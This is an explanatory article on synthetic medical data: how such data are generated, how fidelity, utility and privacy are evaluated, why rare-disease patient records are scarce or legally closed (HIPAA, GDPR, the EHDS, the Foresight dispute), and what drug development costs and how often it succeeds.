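# Synthetic data in clinical and drug-discovery AI: why real data are scarce, how substitutes are made, and how they fail

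## What synthetic medical data are and what they are asked to do

Synthetic medical data are patient records, scans, trial participants or molecular measurements generated by a model or simulation rather than observed in patients or experiments. The FDA, the US drug and medical device regulator, adds in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* (2024) that such data generally mirror the structure and relationships of real patient data without containing "any real or specific information about individuals". Excluding such information is an aim that a particular dataset may not achieve.

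Synthetic data attract interest because machine-learning models need many examples and medicine often has few. Some diseases are rare, privacy law keeps hospital records closed, and testing a drug in people takes an expensive trial. Pharmacologists have simulated patients for decades, using equations for how the body absorbs and clears a drug, and regulators routinely accept the results. According to *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development* (Pasculli, Virgolin and colleagues, 2025), AI methods and computing power have only in the last ten years or so allowed researchers to fit a model to a table of real patients and reliably produce a new table of artificial ones. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that synthetic data are poorly suited to many of their existing and proposed uses, although some vendors promote the artificial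 tables as just as useful as the originals.

Suppose a hospital has treated 60 patients with a rare metabolic disease and wants a model that flags the disease from routine blood tests and symptoms. It has plenty of records of people without the disease, but 60 positive cases are very few to learn from, and its lawyers won't let it send those records to a university group that has offered to help. Somebody suggests creating synthetic patients. The 60 real records would usually be called the source data, and the program that creates new ones would be called the generator.

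### Four kinds of synthetic data

The hospital's simplest option is rule-based simulation, in which people write down what a record should look like and a program generates records that fit. *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows* describes how staff of the Czech national health information system did this for their registries. They kept the layout of the tables, filled each field with permitted values or numbers from a set range, and gave each artificial person the same random identifier across selected registries so that a query joining two of them would still run. Researchers write and debug their queries on the artificial tables, and the queries then run on the real ones. Rules can be far more elaborate, as the pharmacologists' equations are, but they would still give the hospital only what its doctors already knew about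 the disease.

Alternatively, the hospital could fit a generator to its 60 records. This program adjusts its parameters until its output statistically resembles the source data, and can then produce any number of new records. Pasculli and colleagues call this data-driven generation, as opposed to process-driven generation, which starts from known mechanisms. It doesn't require anyone to understand the disease, but if all 60 patients are adults, the generator can't learn from their records what the disease looks like in children.

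Partly synthetic records are real patient records in which some values are synthetic. A hospital might swap birth dates and postcodes for invented ones, or fill in a missing blood result with a model's prediction, which statisticians call imputation. The other values still come from a real person, so a risk of re-identification remains. A dataset that mixes whole real records with whole synthetic ones is called a hybrid, and adding synthetic records to real ones is called augmentation, though usage varies. The review *Synthetic data in rheumatology* reserves "augmentation" for transforming or resampling real records, for instance by rotating a scan.

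In drug discovery, synthetic data often come from physics or from a model of molecular structure. A program computes how a candidate molecule sits in a protein, or its binding affinity, meaning how strongly it attaches. In *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) classify such output as simulated data, which rest on background knowledge about the world and need few or no collected records. Their example is the AI system AlphaFold, which predicted over 180 million protein structures after researchers had taken more than fifty years to map about 100,000. But AlphaFold doesn't fit that category neatly, because its developers trained it on the experimentally mapped structures. It therefore partly resembles a generator fitted to collected data, and gaps in the measured structures can carry over into the computed ones.

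### Four jobs

A dataset that is good for one purpose can be useless for another. In *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, Baschet, Marque and colleagues (2026) complain that people routinely conflate two roles of synthetic data. One is to stand in for real records by matching them, and the other is to go beyond those records and simulate what nobody has observed, such as a hypothetical treatment. Kulynych and colleagues define separate formal tests of success for three uses (sharing, training and statistical estimation), and drug discovery adds a fourth use.

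**Standing in for records that cannot be shared.** The hospital sends the university a synthetic table in place of the real one. The synthetic table succeeds if the university's analyses give nearly the same answers as they would on the real table, and if nobody can use it to work out whose records were in the real one. If $S$ is the real table and $\tilde{S}$ is the synthetic one, the first condition is $f(\tilde{S}) \approx f(S)$ for every analysis $f$ that the university wants to run.

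**Enlarging a training set.** The hospital keeps its 60 records and adds synthetic ones before training the diagnostic model. The additions succeed if they reduce the model's error on the real patients it will later be used for, so that $L_Q(\theta_{aug}) < L_Q(\theta_{base})$. Here $L_Q$ is the error in that target population, and $\theta_{aug}$ and $\theta_{base}$ are the models trained with and without the synthetic records. The synthetic records do not have to reproduce the source data, provided the error falls.

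**Adding participants to a statistical analysis.** Suppose the hospital tests a drug, recruits too few people and adds generated participants to the trial. They help if the estimated effect $\hat{\theta}$ is closer on average to the true effect $\theta$ than it would be without them, or $E[(\hat{\theta}_{aug}-\theta)^2] < E[(\hat{\theta}_{base}-\theta)^2]$. This is harder to check than a diagnosis because nobody knows the true effect, and held-back patients can't reveal it. The analysis must also keep its false-positive rate, which is how often it finds an effect when there is none, at the stated level.

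**Supplying chemical or toxicity data.** A chemist looking for a drug for the 60 patients wants to know how thousands of molecules that haven't been made would bind, and which would be toxic to the liver. Synthetic data succeed here if they match what a laboratory would measure. They often don't describe patients, so they don't need to resemble real ones or protect anyone's privacy.

A "synthetic control arm" in a clinical trial often consists of real patients. The control arm is the group that does not receive the new treatment. When researchers cannot recruit one, they may use data on patients from earlier trials, disease registries or hospital records. A clearer name for such a group is an external control arm. Pasculli and colleagues searched the literature and found many papers that called these observed patients "synthetic", including one that had taken them from a national cancer registry.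 Other researchers, including an FDA employee, had objected that the word suggests partly fabricated data. The same review counted more than 45 licensed drugs whose evidence included external controls made up of observed patients, but found no drug or device registered solely or mainly on AI-generated data. Anyone who takes "synthetic" literally will wrongly conclude that generated patients were used in the evidence for those drugs.

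The term "digital twin" is nearly as ambiguous. In trials, it usually means a model's prediction of how a particular participant would have fared without the treatment. Baschet and colleagues, writing about cardiology, use it to mean a model of one person that updates continuously with that person's measurements.

### Fidelity, utility and privacy

Evaluations of synthetic data mostly measure three properties, which Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues (2026) define in *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data match the statistical patterns of the source data. Utility is how well they serve a stated task, such as training a diagnostic model. Privacy is whether they avoid exposing confidential information about patients.

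Fidelity is easy to overestimate. Suppose that among the hospital's 60 patients heart damage mostly affects the older ones, and that a crude generator fills in each column separately, drawing an age group from the real age groups and then, without looking at the age, a heart finding from the real heart findings. The result could be this:

| Age group | Source data: heart damage | Source data: none | Synthetic data: heart damage | Synthetic data: none |
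|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 6 | 24 | 15 | 15 |
| 40 and over | 24 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| All patients | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each column of the synthetic records, taken alone, matches the source data, with half the patients aged 40 or over and half having heart damage. But 80% of the older real patients have heart damage, compared with 20% of the younger ones, while in the synthetic data the figure is 50% for both groups. Predicting heart damage from age alone would be correct for 48 of the 60 real patients but only 30 of the 60 synthetic ones, which is no better than chance. A model trained only on the synthetic records would therefore learn no association between age and heart damage.

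NHS Digital's *artificial data generator*, which produces artificial versions of English hospital data, deliberately works this way. The program collects national totals for each field, drops patient identifiers and suppresses small counts. Staff check the totals for anything that could identify a person. A separate step with no access to individual records then draws values field by field and joins them into rows. Leaving out the links between fields protects patients, but NHS Digital warns that nobody can use the result to gain insights or to build models that would transfer to real data. Mumme, Walsh and colleagues examined the released hospital data in *Children of the 90s and Synthetic Health Data*. They found that single variables such as age were broadly right, but cancer diagnoses did not rise with age and there was practically no association between diagnosis and treatment. The data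 can still be useful, because the researchers whom Mumme and colleagues consulted (just 24 survey replies from 230 people) mostly wanted synthetic records for testing code and learning how the real ones are laid out, and nobody proposed analysing them in place of the real data.

Checking pairs of columns would expose the fault in the table, but it can miss others. For example, a disease might be severe in people who carry exactly one of two gene variants and mild in people who carry both or neither, with all four combinations equally common. Neither variant alone is associated with severity, so a synthetic dataset could match the real data on every pair of columns and still lose the rule that fully determines severity. For this reason, *Anonymized but Useful Synthetic Tabular Health Data* measures fidelity on single columns, on pairs and on all columns jointly. One of its joint checks involves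 training a classifier to tell synthetic rows from real ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing on rows that were not used to train it, the two sets are hard to tell apart.

Synthetic data can match their source data perfectly and still misrepresent the disease. If the source hospital is a specialist centre that sees the worst cases, a faithful generator will produce a population of worst cases. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* therefore distinguishes statistical fidelity from clinical validity (faithfulness to real disease) and from any benefit to clinical decisions.

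Synthetic data can also have high utility without high fidelity. A synthetic dataset might get the patients' occupations badly wrong and still train a good diagnostic model, if occupation has no bearing on the disease. *Fidelity-agnostic synthetic data generation improves utility while retaining privacy* treats the two as separate aims partly because closer resemblance to the source data may make it easier to match a synthetic record to a real person.

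*An ELIXIR scoping review on domain-specific evaluation metrics for synthetic data* distinguishes two kinds of privacy failure. In identity disclosure, an attacker establishes that a given person was in the source data. In attribute disclosure, an attacker who already knows some facts about a person infers a sensitive one. An attack of the first kind is called membership inference. It would be serious for the hospital because all 60 people in its data have the disease, so anyone who learned that a neighbour was among them would also learn the neighbour's diagnosis. Differential privacy limits this risk mathematically by capping how much any one person's record can change what a generator releases.

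The three properties trade off against one another. If the hospital copied its 60 records and labelled them synthetic, the copies would have perfect fidelity and the same utility as the real data, but they would provide no privacy.

### Testing on real patients

The usual test of utility is "train on synthetic, test on real", which Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, proposed while generating artificial intensive-care recordings. At the hospital it would run as follows:

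1. Set aside 20 of the 60 patients, along with some people who do not have the disease, before doing anything else.
2. Fit the generator to the remaining records only.
3. Generate synthetic people, each with a label for disease or no disease.
4. Train the diagnostic model on the synthetic people alone.
5. Count its errors on the real people set aside in step 1.

The order matters because a generator that had access to all 60 patients could pass traces of the test cases into the training data and inflate the model's score. The score also needs a baseline, normally the same kind of model trained on the 40 real patients. In one demonstration with handwritten digits, Hyland and colleagues got 99.1% accuracy after training on real images and 97.5% after training on synthetic ones. If the hospital wants to enlarge its training set rather than replace it, the fair comparison is between a model trained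 on the 40 real patients plus synthetic ones and a model trained on the same 40 alone.

The reverse procedure, training on real data and testing on synthetic data, is a weaker test. A generator that kept producing the same few typical patients would score well, because a model trained on real cases can easily classify typical patients.

If a model detects a disease in 16 of 20 test patients who have it, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) advises against splitting small datasets because the split leaves too few patients to build a reliable model and too few to judge it. Testing a model on the same patients used to train it is worse. The paper demonstrates this with a trauma trial of 20,207 people, using the c statistic, which is 0.5 for random guessing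 and 1 for perfect separation of people who have the outcome from those who do not. The large-sample value was 0.815, but models built on small subsets of the trial, the smallest with 200 people, appeared to score anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1 when tested on their own training data.

Collins and colleagues recommend resampling, which uses every patient. The hospital could divide its 60 patients into five groups of 12. For each group, it would fit a new generator and a new diagnostic model to the other 48 patients, then test the diagnostic model on the 12 left out. The generator has to be refitted each time because otherwise information from the test patients would again leak into the training data.

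All of this is still internal validation, since every patient comes from one hospital. External validation tests the finished model on real data from a hospital, period or population not used to build it. A clinic elsewhere may use a different laboratory, see milder cases or diagnose them later, and a model can lose much of its accuracy there. Even after a model passes one external validation, Collins and colleagues expect its performance to vary between places and over time, and they consider it misleading to call a model "validated" just because someone has done a validation study.

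When a disease is rare, patients from outside the hospital are scarce too. Kulynych and colleagues point out that testing a model takes fewer patients than training one, perhaps hundreds rather than thousands, so a hospital with too few patients to train a model without synthetic data may still have enough to check the effect of using them. If a clinic abroad offered our hospital data from another 30 patients, there would be a strong case for using them for testing rather than training.

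## Why patient records are scarce or closed to researchers

Even if the clinic abroad offers our hospital its 30 patients' records, 30 may be too few to make much difference. The clinic's lawyers may also refuse to release the records, or the records may not fit ours because the clinic measures and codes things differently. These are separate causes of what people often call "data scarcity", and a generator doesn't help equally with each.

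### Too few patients

In the United States, a disease is legally rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people. The EU's limit is 5 in 10,000 people. *Synthetic datasets for open software development in rare disease research* (Al-Dhamari, Abu Attieh and Prasser, 2024) gives these thresholds as about 1 in 1,700 for the US and 1 in 2,000 for Europe. Both definitions exist mainly to decide which drugs qualify for special incentives.

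In 2020 Nguengang Wakap and colleagues counted 6,172 rare diseases in Orphanet, the European reference database. They estimated that 3.5% to 5.9% of people have one, or 263 to 446 million worldwide. But about 85% of the diseases they analysed affect fewer than one person in a million, and 149 of the more common ones account for roughly four-fifths of the patients. The rare diseases most people have heard of are among the more common ones. Statistics collected by Al-Dhamari and colleagues put the number of US patients at about 100,000 for sickle cell disease and about 32,000 for cystic fibrosis.

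Whether a dataset is large enough depends on how many patients in it had the outcome the model is meant to predict. Statisticians call each such case an event and divide the number of events by the number of predictors, such as age or a blood test result. Liu and colleagues (2025), citing earlier surveys, report a median of 12.5 events per predictor for clinical prediction models. The figure was 1.7 for one family of cancer models, which combine many smaller models. Machine learning models often need more than 200 events per predictor to be stable, meaning that a different sample of patients would produce much the same model.

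A diagnostic model with ten predictors would then need 10 × 200 = 2,000 patients with the disease. If the disease affects 1 person in 100,000, that is every case in a population of 200 million. The table shows the population needed at other rates, assuming that researchers find every patient and obtain every record.

| How common the disease is | Population needed for 12.5 events per predictor (125 patients) | Population needed for 200 events per predictor (2,000 patients) |
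|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 250,000 | 4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.5 million | 200 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 125 million | 2 billion |

Predicting the patients' outcomes is even harder. If the model has to predict which of them will die within a year, and one in ten does, all these populations must be ten times as large.

With ten predictors, our hospital's 60 patients provide six events per predictor. Even a much larger dataset can still be too small. *Synthetic data generation* (2025), a perspective article on rare disease research, describes a synthetic cohort that D'Amico and colleagues built from 944 real patients with myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of blood disorders. If all 944 had the outcome of interest, they would support only four predictors at 200 events per predictor.

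The figure of 200 isn't a fixed requirement. Simple regression models usually need far fewer events, and the hospital could keep only its three best predictors, which would give it 20 events for each. But it can't reach 2,000 events by generating 1,940 more patients, because everything in the table about the disease would still come from the same 60 people unless the generator drew on outside knowledge.

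### Records that exist but may not be used

A region of a million people has about ten patients with a 1-in-100,000 disease, so any sizeable study has to pool records from many hospitals. *Synthetic data generation* reports that two privacy laws, HIPAA in the US and GDPR in Europe, restrict access to these records. Both laws allow research, but hospitals add to the barrier by interpreting them cautiously.

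HIPAA, passed in 1996, binds insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the firms that process data for them. They may use a record for treatment or billing without asking the patient. To share it with researchers, they generally need the patient's written authorisation or a review board's waiver. They can also release a "limited data set", which leaves out names and street addresses but may keep dates and postcodes, if the recipient signs an agreement on how to use it. HIPAA doesn't restrict de-identified records. A hospital can de-identify them by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small, or by deleting 18 listed kinds of identifier. But HIPAA doesn't require a hospital to give researchers anything, so a cautious one can refuse.

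The GDPR, which has applied in the EU since 2018 and which the UK kept in amended form after leaving, prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent or scientific research under EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Countries have written their research exceptions differently, which complicates sending records from a clinic in one country to a hospital in another. Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, but the standard is demanding. Jiang, Domingues and Mendes explain in *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* (2025) that data are anonymous only if nobody could reasonably re-identify the people in them, given the time, cost and technology required, and that jurisdictions differ on what is reasonable.

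Replacing names with codes usually doesn't make patient records anonymous to a hospital that keeps the list linking the two. The UK's Court of Appeal similarly considered the position of the organisation holding the data when it judged whether people were identifiable in *DSG Retail v Information Commissioner*, a 2026 case about data security. The law firm Bevan Brittan covers the case in *Data Matters April 2026*.

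The European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327) goes further than either law, because it will oblige hospitals and other holders of health data to make them available. Researchers will apply to a national health data access body for a permit and work on the records in a secure computing environment, from which they may take out only results that identify nobody. The data will be anonymised, or coded if the research can't be done with anonymised data. The regulation allows the data to be used to train and test medical AI, but not for advertising or for decisions against people about jobs or insurance. Patients can opt out. The regulation came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on research use apply only from March 2029, and those for genetic and some other data from 2031. In late 2026, our hospital therefore can't yet use it to obtain the foreign clinic's records.

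The legal status of synthetic records is unsettled, so much depends on the judgement of individual institutions. *Rethinking Trust in Synthetic Health Data* (Declerck, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which draws on seven EU-funded projects, reports that institutions are often cautious even with synthetic records when the disease is rare or the group of patients is small.

### Why removing names protects rare-disease patients poorly

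The institutions have reason to be nervous, because a patient with a rare disease can be unique in the data even after the identifiers are removed. An American hospital that deletes all 18 of HIPAA's identifiers can still publish each patient's diagnosis, sex, year of birth (except for the very old) and, in most places, the first three digits of the ZIP code. If those three digits cover a million people, about ten of them have a disease that affects 1 in 100,000. Two sexes and, say, 80 birth years give 160 possible combinations. If the patients are spread evenly across these, each has about a 95% chance of being the only one with that combination. For diabetes, at a rate of 7%, about 440 patients would share each combination.

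Anyone who has read a local newspaper story about a 34-year-old woman with the disease could then find her row and read the rest. HIPAA also requires that the hospital not know of a way to identify someone from what remains, but this safeguard depends heavily on the hospital thinking of such ways. Jiang and colleagues list three risks that European data protection authorities look for, and this example contains all of them: someone can single out a person's record, link it to another source, and infer a sensitive fact from it.

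Al-Dhamari and colleagues point out that disclosure can expose patients to stigma, discrimination or harassment. They add that rare-disease records need their own privacy methods, which researchers can't develop openly while the records stay closed. To get around this, they built a rule-based simulation from published statistics alone, for testing software.

A leak of de-identified data can close records to all researchers, as happened in 2026 at UK Biobank, which holds health information on more than 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank gives researchers only de-identified data, and in April it found some of those data listed for sale on a Chinese consumer website. According to its statement *A message to our participants*, the data had gone to researchers at three academic institutions, the website's owner removed the listings, and there was no evidence that anyone had been identified against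 their will. The charity suspended the three institutions and paused access for all other researchers (*UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

### The dispute over Foresight

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained an AI model called Foresight on patient records from almost the whole of England. Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as autocomplete predicts the next word. The project led to a dispute, although no data had leaked. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the training data contained over 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, from about 57 million people between November 2018 and December 2023. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, argued that records on this scale let researchers study minority groups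 and rare diseases that smaller datasets often overlook. This argument is reasonable, because 57 million people would include about 570 patients with a disease that affects 1 in 100,000, nearly ten times as many as our hospital has.

Some of the records came from general practitioners (GPs). Each GP practice in England is the data controller for its own patients' records, so its partners decide what to share and are legally responsible for those decisions (Ali, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, 2026). During the pandemic, the government had practices supply coded records to NHS England for COVID-19 purposes, and researchers could use them only for COVID-19 research. The Foresight team knew about this limit and noted it in their slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025).

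The team announced the model in May 2025. GPs' representatives were objecting by early June, Digital Health News reported in *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it hadn't known anyone was training an AI model on the pandemic data. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The chair of the Royal College (2025) wanted to be sure nobody was using patients' data "beyond its scope". NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

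NHS England defended itself largely on security grounds. Only approved researchers had access, they worked inside its closed computing environment, and staff checked any results before release. These safeguards don't address the GPs' question, which was whether they had supplied the records for this purpose at all. More relevantly, NHS England said that a GP advisory group had reviewed its data-sharing agreement with the consortium behind the research, but reviewing that agreement did not mean agreeing to this particular model.

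It is unclear whether Foresight counted as COVID-19 research. The researchers were predicting direct and indirect outcomes of COVID-19, and a pandemic that disrupted every hospital in the country had indirect effects on almost every disease. NHS England's case study also lists expanding beyond COVID-19 research as a future aim, which implies that the work so far had stayed within that limit. But a model that learns to predict any of more than 40,000 kinds of medical event is useful for much more than COVID-19.

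The campaign group medConfidential (2025) took its own complaint to the ICO that July. In September, the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to its log entry for an information request, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). The fullest account of the ICO's decision is in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is openly hostile to the project. According to that account, the ICO found that the data controller was NHS England rather than Health Data Research UK, the institute whose data science centre had brought the consortium together. In the same account, the ICO accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project but found that the researchers hadn't followed NHS England's rules.

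When NHS England paused their access, the researchers had trained several versions of the model and run initial evaluations but hadn't yet asked to export the results, according to a passage medConfidential quotes from their August 2026 preprint. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential fairly asks what the claims of success at the launch were based on. The pause has kept outsiders from learning whether a model trained on a whole population predicts rare diseases any better.

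The government has loosened the COVID-19 limit, but not in a way that helps Foresight, whose 57 million people never signed up to a study. Under directions in force since February 2026, approved studies can obtain their own participants' pandemic GP records for other health research (Gray, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, written for NHS England's board). The participants must have given explicit consent, or the study must have lawful authority to include people who lack the capacity to give it. UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England were seeking approval in March. In a written answer that month, the health minister Zubir Ahmed also promised to move decisions about research access to national and regional level (Ahmed, *General Practitioners*). Ali worries that this shifts control from clinicians to politicians.

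Synthetic records would not have avoided the dispute, because someone must first fit the generator to the real records, and the GPs could have objected to that use too. Jiang and colleagues similarly point out that people who consented to one use of their data may not have agreed to have synthetic data made from it.

### Records that cannot be combined

NHS England describes the Foresight data as "broad but shallow" and hopes to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans. Our hospital wants to detect its disease from blood tests, so those 570 patients' records would be of little use to it without the test results. Those results are held in many separate hospital systems.

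Combining records from different hospitals is slow. One laboratory may report a blood glucose of 99 milligrams per decilitre and another the same result as 5.5 millimoles per litre. These are easy to convert if somebody recorded the unit, but differences in how laboratories run a test or doctors use a code are harder to spot. Researchers try to solve this with a common data model, a shared layout and vocabulary into which each hospital translates its records. This can work on a large scale. *Synthetic data generation* cites one effort with 25 data partners in 11 European countries and another that converted more than 380 million outpatient records. But Declerck and colleagues found that hospitals using the same data model still assigned different standard codes to similar laboratory measurements, and several of their projects needed substantial work to align the data before they could generate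 or test anything.

Records of rare diseases are harder to find because ICD-10, a classification that hospitals use widely, has no separate code for most of them. A hospital may file a patient under a broader category, and researchers cannot later recover the exact disease from that code. Orphanet gives each rare disease its own number (sickle cell disease is 232), but researchers can search by that number only if the hospital has recorded it.

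Some diagnoses are missing from the data researchers use. Gray notes that some diagnoses and risk factors appear only in the GP record, so a researcher with hospital data alone would wrongly assume those patients don't have the condition. Other patients have no diagnosis in any record, since few doctors know the rarer diseases well. Suppose 90 people in our hospital's records have the metabolic disease, but doctors have recognised it in only 60. The other 30 would be counted among the healthy comparison patients. A model that correctly flagged all 90 would appear to raise 30 false alarms, so it would be trained to ignore whatever those 30 had in common. If they were the milder or less typical cases, the model would end up finding the kinds of patients the hospital's doctors already recognise.

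Some people hardly appear in the records because they can't get to a doctor, can't afford one or have opted out. How much this matters depends on the disease. In the US statistics that Al-Dhamari and colleagues used, 73% of people with sickle cell disease are African-American, compared with 3.5% of people with cystic fibrosis. A dataset that missed half of all African-American patients would lose more than a third of its sickle cell cases but under 2% of its cystic fibrosis cases. Merging datasets can widen these gaps. Declerck and colleagues warn that translating records into a common format can leave out smaller groups, and that checks of fidelity to the translated data may miss the loss.

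Asking for consent has a similar drawback, because the people who agree may not represent everyone who was asked. Only about 5.5% of the people UK Biobank invited took part. In 2017, Fry and colleagues found that these volunteers smoked less and reported fewer illnesses than the general population, and lived in less deprived areas than people who hadn't joined. The consent rule that now governs England's pandemic GP records respects patients' wishes better than Foresight did, but it leaves researchers with a less representative set of patients.

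## Why human and chemical data are scarce in drug discovery

Hospitals create records whenever they treat people, so the records exist even when researchers can't use them. But there are no data on how a new drug affects people until people have taken it, and its developer reaches that stage only after years of cheaper tests that measure something else.

### From the laboratory to the Phase 3 trial

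Suppose a chemist wants to treat our hospital's 60 patients and suspects that an overactive enzyme causes their disease. The work starts with an assay, a laboratory test of what a molecule does to a protein or to cells. A robot puts thousands of molecules into tiny wells with the enzyme, and a detector records how much each one slows the enzyme. A large automated screen costs roughly a dollar or less per molecule, and such results are plentiful. ChEMBL, a free database at the European Bioinformatics Institute, contains more than 20 million measurements, mostly from published papers.

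A molecule that blocks an enzyme in a laboratory test may never reach that enzyme in a patient. Chemists therefore make variants and measure whether they dissolve, pass through a layer of gut cells and resist breakdown by liver cells. Public data on these properties are much scarcer than data on enzyme blocking. One dataset on passage through gut cells, widely used to train models, covers 906 molecules.

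After testing the drug in animals, which are an imperfect guide to people, the developer applies to the FDA for permission to start human trials. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, describe three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for early signs that the drug works in several hundred patients. Phase 3 measures benefits and harms in 300 to 3,000 patients or more, and usually neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug.

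The table's costs for animal tests and trials come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). They are averages per drug in 2018 dollars, and each phase typically includes two or three trials. The Phase 1 figure for public data comes from Lombardo, Berellini and Obach (2018), who collected measurements of how people's bodies distribute and clear drugs after injection into a vein.

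| Step | What researchers measure | Rough cost | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assay | Effect on a protein or on cells | $1 or less per molecule | Over 20 million measurements |
| Absorption and breakdown tests | Passage through gut cells, survival in liver cells | Tens to hundreds of dollars per molecule | Often hundreds or thousands of molecules per test |
| Animal tests | Harm, blood levels, effect on a model of the disease | $11.8 million per drug, including the laboratory work | Mostly in companies' own files |
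| Phase 1 | Safety, dose and blood levels in about 51 people per trial | $7.1 million | Basic blood-level data for 1,352 drugs |
| Phase 2 | Early signs of benefit in about 235 patients per trial | $21.0 million | Group averages, if the sponsor posts them |
| Phase 3 | Benefit and harm in about 630 patients per trial | $89.3 million | Marketed drugs number only in the thousands |

A Phase 3 trial with 630 patients produces a great deal of data about them, but it provides only one example for a model that has to predict which molecules will work. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a perspective article in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, distinguishes discovering a ligand (a molecule that binds to a target) from discovering a drug. One of its authors, writing in the Timmerman Report, contrasts the million or more ligands in public databases with the few thousand drugs on the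 market, and warns that AI can become very good at finding ligands without a matching increase in drugs.

This also limits what synthetic data can add. A generator fitted to assay results can produce millions more of them, and a physics simulation can compute binding for molecules that nobody has made. Both add data to the top row of the table. Whether blocking the enzyme would help the 60 patients depends on how the disease works, and the examples a model might learn this from are in the bottom two rows.

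### What a new drug costs

Estimates of the cost of developing one drug range from $314 million to $4.46 billion, according to Sertkaya and colleagues. For their own estimate, they multiply the cost per patient in each trial phase, taken from companies' signed contracts, by the number of patients and trials. Adding the costs of laboratory work, FDA review and studies after approval gives $172.7 million for a drug that succeeds.

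Most drugs fail, so they then divide the cost of each stage by a drug's chance of reaching the market from that stage. About one in eight drugs that enter Phase 1 wins approval, so the $7.1 million cost of Phase 1 becomes about $57 million per approved drug. With failures included, the total is $515.8 million. They then add the 11% a year that investors could have earned elsewhere while waiting, which brings the total to $879.3 million.

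In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) compared what 268 drug developers spent on research with the number of patient-months in their trials. A patient-month is one person enrolled for one month. Each extra patient-month was associated with about $6,475 of spending. At that rate, a year-long trial with 630 people costs 630 × 12 × $6,475, or about $49 million, which includes a share of the company's laboratory work and overheads. They then added up the patient-months for 38 drugs approved in 2019.

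Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) looked for companies that had told US financial regulators what they spent on a particular drug. They found usable figures for 63 of the 355 drugs approved from 2009 to 2018, and these figures came disproportionately from smaller firms.

| | Sertkaya and colleagues | Mulcahy and colleagues | Wouters and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of costs | Trial contracts | Companies' total research spending | Companies' reported spending on single drugs |
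| Annual return on capital | 11% | 8.1% | 10.5% |
| Median cost, with failures and capital | Not estimated | $708 million | $985 million |
| Mean cost, with failures and capital | $879 million | $1.31 billion | $1.34 billion |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the estimates are compared on the same basis. The means are far above the medians because a few drugs are extremely expensive to develop. Mulcahy and colleagues found that leaving out two of their 38 drugs lowered the mean to $950 million. They also counted every trial completed before approval, including trials for other diseases. With the 11% return, their median would have been $809 million. DiMasi and colleagues' older, much-quoted estimate of $2.8 billion relies on confidential company figures that outsiders can't check.

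Clinical testing makes up roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of drug development. Sertkaya and colleagues put it at 68% of direct spending, 60.5% when failures are included, and 53% when capital costs are added. The share falls because a company pays for laboratory work on many candidates that never reach a patient, and pays for it earliest. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) found a similar share, 50% to 58%, in the few studies that broke down the total. The split between laboratory and clinic in Sertkaya's model is largely an assumption, because the team had little data on laboratory and animal work and set its cost at 44.6% of clinical costs, a ratio from the DiMasi study. The cost of a single Phase 3 trial is also uncertain. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* gives published medians ranging from $19 million to $200 million.

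### How many drugs succeed

*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 12,728 decisions on drug programmes between 2011 and 2020. It found that 52.0% of programmes in Phase 1 succeeded, as did 28.9% in Phase 2 and 57.8% in Phase 3, and that regulators approved 90.6% of those submitted. At these rates, 7.9% of programmes that enter Phase 1, or about one in 13, would be approved.

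The newer count gives a higher success rate. Eighteen large companies took 2,092 active ingredients into trials from 2006 to 2022 and won 274 approvals, or 13.1%. (The paper's headline figure of 14.3% is the average of the 18 companies' separate rates.) Large companies may choose better drug candidates, but the newer method also counts a drug as a success once it is approved for any disease, while the older one treats each disease as a separate attempt.

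Drugs fail most often in Phase 2 because it is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. AI doesn't seem to have changed this. IQVIA, which sells health care and trial data, compared AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies with other programmes at similar companies. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase 1 over the latest three years, a much higher rate than the other programmes. In Phase 2 they succeeded about as often as the others, and too few had finished Phase 3 to compare.

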